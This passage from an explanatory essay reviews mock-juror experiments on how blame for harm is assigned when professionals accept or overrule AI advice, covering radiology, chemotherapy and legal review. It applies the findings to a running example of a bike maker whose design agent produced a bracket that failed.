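Mock jurors in experiments judge cases in which a human check has already failed. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes one such experiment, published by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in 2025. More than 1,300 people read about radiologists accused of missing something on a scan. In one of the two cases, a stroke patient had bleeding in the brain. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had detected the bleed.

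| What the mock jurors read about the brain scan | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist missed the bleed, with no mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The radiologist and the AI both missed it | 50% |
| Both missed it, and jurors learned how often the AI wrongly clears a scan | About 33% |
| The radiologist missed it, but the AI had flagged it | Nearly 75% |

Xi and Shroff (2025), in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, give this study the highest rating for quality of evidence. The rating is fair for the comparison between groups, because the researchers assigned participants to them at random. But real jurors hear witnesses and deliberate before they decide, so the percentages may not be the same in real trials.

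Whether an AI system raises a hospital's legal risk depends on how often the radiologist accepts its warnings, because an overruled warning is proof that somebody could have seen the bleed. If the percentages in the table are the chance of losing a lawsuit over each missed bleed, a radiologist who works without AI and misses 100 bleeds can expect to lose 56 cases. If an AI system flags 80 of those bleeds and the radiologist accepts 60 of the warnings, the expected number of lost cases falls to 25, with 15 from the 20 overruled warnings and 10 from the 20 bleeds that both missed. If the radiologist overrules all 80 warnings, it rises to 70.

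Those figures leave out false alarms. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, argues that the harsh treatment of radiologists who disagree with AI discourages them from doing so, and that patients then go through unnecessary scans and worry.

The equivalent for a bike maker would be a second AI system that checks the agent's designs. If it warns about fatigue and the engineer overrules it, the rider's lawyer will show the warning to the jury. An honest company can respond by taking warnings seriously, but a less honest one might switch the second system off or avoid keeping its reports.

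Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, studied treatment instead of diagnosis. Participants read about a cancer patient harmed by a dose of chemotherapy. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

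American participants rated doctors who accepted a standard recommendation 5.45 on average, and doctors who rejected one 4.74. When the recommendation was unusual, they rated accepting it 5.16 and rejecting it 5.03, a difference too small to be conclusive. German doctors, whose profession supplies the expert witnesses in German courts, also rated rejecting standard advice lower (5.31) than accepting it (6.03). The American results matched those in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, which reports an experiment that Tobia and colleagues ran with 2,000 people in March 2020.

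If jurors treated engineers in the same way, an engineer who approved an agent's unconventional bracket would get no more blame than one who insisted on a conventional design that also failed. Engineers would then have little legal reason to be especially wary of unusual designs. The finding is not very firm, though, because the test for equal treatment could rule out only differences larger than half a standard deviation. The researchers also excluded 1,089 of the 2,291 American participants, under rules set in advance, for failing attention checks or not finishing, whereas a court can't remove inattentive jurors so easily.

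### A second look at the same scan

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up by Bernstein and colleagues, tested whether the radiologist's way of working affects jurors. It used the brain bleed again, with 282 participants. The AI flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient suffered permanent brain damage. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist looked at it both before and after seeing the result.

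Of the 142 people who read about a single look, 106 (74.7 percent) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of the 140 who read about two looks (52.9 percent). The difference is 22 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 11 to 33. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that the first group was almost 50 percent more likely to side with the patient, but the increase calculated from these figures is 41 percent.

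The extra look did not help this patient, since the radiologist made the same mistake twice. Jurors could still have good reason to give the radiologist credit for it, because a person who forms an opinion before seeing the AI's answer has a real chance of noticing something different. Ziadeh and Knoche cite studies in which working in that order led to better decisions.

The experiment can't establish that jurors were responding to the radiologist's care, because the description left out how carefully the radiologist had looked each time. A radiologist who glanced at the scan for five seconds before opening the AI's result could truthfully claim to have read the scan twice. Penn State acknowledges that the study did not explore why the second reading helped.

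None of the juror experiments described here separated the effect of checking from the effect of having a record of it. That would take at least four versions of the story, in which the radiologist's first reading is either thorough or hasty and the hospital's system either records it or doesn't. If jurors care about the checking, a thorough reading should reduce blame even when the radiologist's testimony is the only evidence of it. A hasty reading with a time stamp should reduce blame almost as much as a thorough one if jurors care about the record.

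Until someone does, the bike maker's lawyers could reasonably advise the company to have its engineers record an opinion before they open the agent's summary. This could improve the reviews or just add a second signature to the form, depending on how the company does it. It is also uncertain whether this would help in court for this failure. The bracket agent never raised fatigue, and AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether two readings reduce blame when the AI has missed the problem too.

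In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, Liu and Li (2026) found what seems to be the opposite pattern. They gave each of 300 adults one of three descriptions of a legal decision that had turned out badly, then asked them to rate the responsibility of the human reviewer and the AI from 1 to 7.

| The reviewer's role | Responsibility of the reviewer | Responsibility of the AI |
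|---|---|---|
| Judged the evidence independently, using AI only to find and organize documents | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Could inspect the evidence and change the AI's recommendation | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Mainly looked for obvious procedural errors before confirming | 3.87 | 4.76 |

The reviewer who checked least therefore received the least blame. This is compatible with the radiology result if people distinguish between having a small role and performing a role badly. The radiologist had full authority over the diagnosis and could exercise it more or less carefully, whereas the third reviewer had little room to intervene. Participants seem to have made some allowance for that, more than Elish's moral crumple zone would predict, although 3.87 is still a lot of blame for someone with so little control.

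The allowance means that a company can reduce the blame on its engineer by giving the engineer less to do in a design review. Liu and Li did not ask about the employer's responsibility, so the experiment can't show whether people would blame the manager who set up such a shallow review. The study is also weak because the three descriptions differed in several respects at once, all the participants were between 18 and 35, and the surviving records do not explain why 18 other people were left out.

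### When jurors want to blame the AI

In Liu and Li's third group, the AI got more blame than the human, but an AI system can't pay damages. Nguyen and colleagues tested how people reassign that blame when the AI can't legally be at fault. They gave 199 mock jurors two each of four invented cases, which involved a voice-cloning scam, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the person who used the AI, the company that offered it and the AI itself. They then learned that an AI system can't bear legal fault and divided it again among the other three.

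In the first round, 69 of the 190 jurors who passed an attention check (36 percent) assigned some of the fault to the AI in at least one case. They did so most often in the manuscript and data cases, where the AI company had contributed to the harm. Whether jurors faulted the AI depended little on how human they considered the AI systems they use in daily life.

One could argue that the company should take over all of its AI's fault, as an employer does for an employee. By that standard, 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73 percent) shifted some of the AI's fault to someone other than the company. Of these, 31 shifted it to the user, 23 to the victim and 17 to both.

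This standard is demanding, because it counts jurors who simply scaled up everyone's share. If a juror gave the victim 10 percent, the company 40, the user 35 and the AI 15, scaling the other three shares up to 100 percent without the AI gives about 12, 47 and 41. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also counted only the answers that gave the victim or user more than a proportional share, which were 26 of 95, or 27 percent. This is the better measure of whether jurors turn against someone in particular. Some of the shifts may still be ordinary inconsistency, because no group answered twice without learning anything new.

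The shifts can substantially change how much of the loss each party bears. One juror started from the percentages above and finished with 25% for the victim, 30% for the company and 45% for the user. Suppose a juror in the bracket case did the same, with the rider as the victim, the model developer as the company and the bike maker as the user. Where each defendant pays only its own share, the developer would owe $30,000 of the rider's $100,000 loss, compared with $55,000 if it had absorbed the agent's fault. The bike maker would owe $45,000 instead of $35,000, and the rider would bear $25,000 instead of $10,000.

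California's ban on the defense that an AI acted autonomously would not prevent this. Much like participants in the second round, jurors under the ban can't assign fault to the AI but may assign it to anyone else in the case.

In a third round, Nguyen and colleagues taught the jurors different rules for calculating payments from fault and showed them the resulting payments on screen. Some of these rules have a cutoff, such as the rule that victims who bear half or more of the fault get nothing. The researchers wanted to know whether jurors would adjust their findings to get around the cutoff.

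Few jurors who learned about a rule with a cliff moved their answers across it. Ten of 258 answers crossed, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. Across all the rules combined, there was a small shift in the victim's favor of 3.9 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 7.6. Jurors who crossed tended to offer a new argument about the facts without mentioning the money, or no argument. One juror reduced the victim's fault from 50 to 49 percent, just enough to preserve the claim, and otherwise repeated the earlier explanation.

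Nguyen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers could make careless AI companies and users jointly liable without leading many jurors to invent fault. The data partly support this, though jurors who have met a badly injured person may be more willing to distort the facts than people reading a paragraph online. Joint liability would protect the rider if jurors shifted the blame to a bankrupt bike maker, but not if they shifted it to the rider. In 23 of the 97 answers, the blame shifted to the victim alone.

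### What carries over to product design

The results for reviewers probably make detection look easier than it is in a design office. In the emissions experiment, more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, so attentive reviewers would soon have expected errors. An engineer who reviews a good agent's work might see one dangerous design in several hundred, and rare faults are easier to miss. Engineers' expertise helps them find faults, but they also work under deadline pressure for longer than a ten-minute experiment.

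The juror results apply to only part of the rider's lawsuit. They mostly concern whether a professional acted reasonably, which matters in a negligence claim and when a jury divides fault, but not for the bike maker's strict liability. Jurors may also judge a manufacturer differently from a doctor. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Hans in which jurors held companies to a higher standard than individuals, but were also more suspicious of the injured people.

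None of the experiments with reviewers changed who would have to pay for a missed error. Beck and colleagues varied a bonus, Holstein and colleagues varied payment for each answer, and Skitka and colleagues varied what people were held accountable for. Nguyen and colleagues did vary legal rules, but only for mock jurors deciding a case after the harm. The experiments with reviewers can suggest how a reviewer might respond if a liability rule created an incentive and the employer passed it on, but they can't show that the rule would create one.

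In a direct test, researchers would give practicing engineers a set of AI-made designs with one planted flaw. They would randomly assign the engineers to rules under which the engineer's firm, the model developer or nobody pays if the flaw gets through, and then count how many engineers find it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase in the share who find the flaw from 50 percent under one rule to 65 percent under another, they would need about 170 engineers per rule, or about 500 in total. Professionals are hard to recruit in such numbers. Tacconelli and colleagues recruited 248 doctors from four German university hospitals, which was short of their target.

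Companies could run a useful test with fewer people. Beck and colleagues suggest hiding deliberately faulty examples throughout a reviewer's work to see whether they are noticed. A bike maker could add a few weak brackets to the normal queue each month, tell its engineers that it does this, and make sure that any they approve are removed before production. It would then know how many of the planted flaws its reviews catch, which it can't learn from signatures or time stamps.
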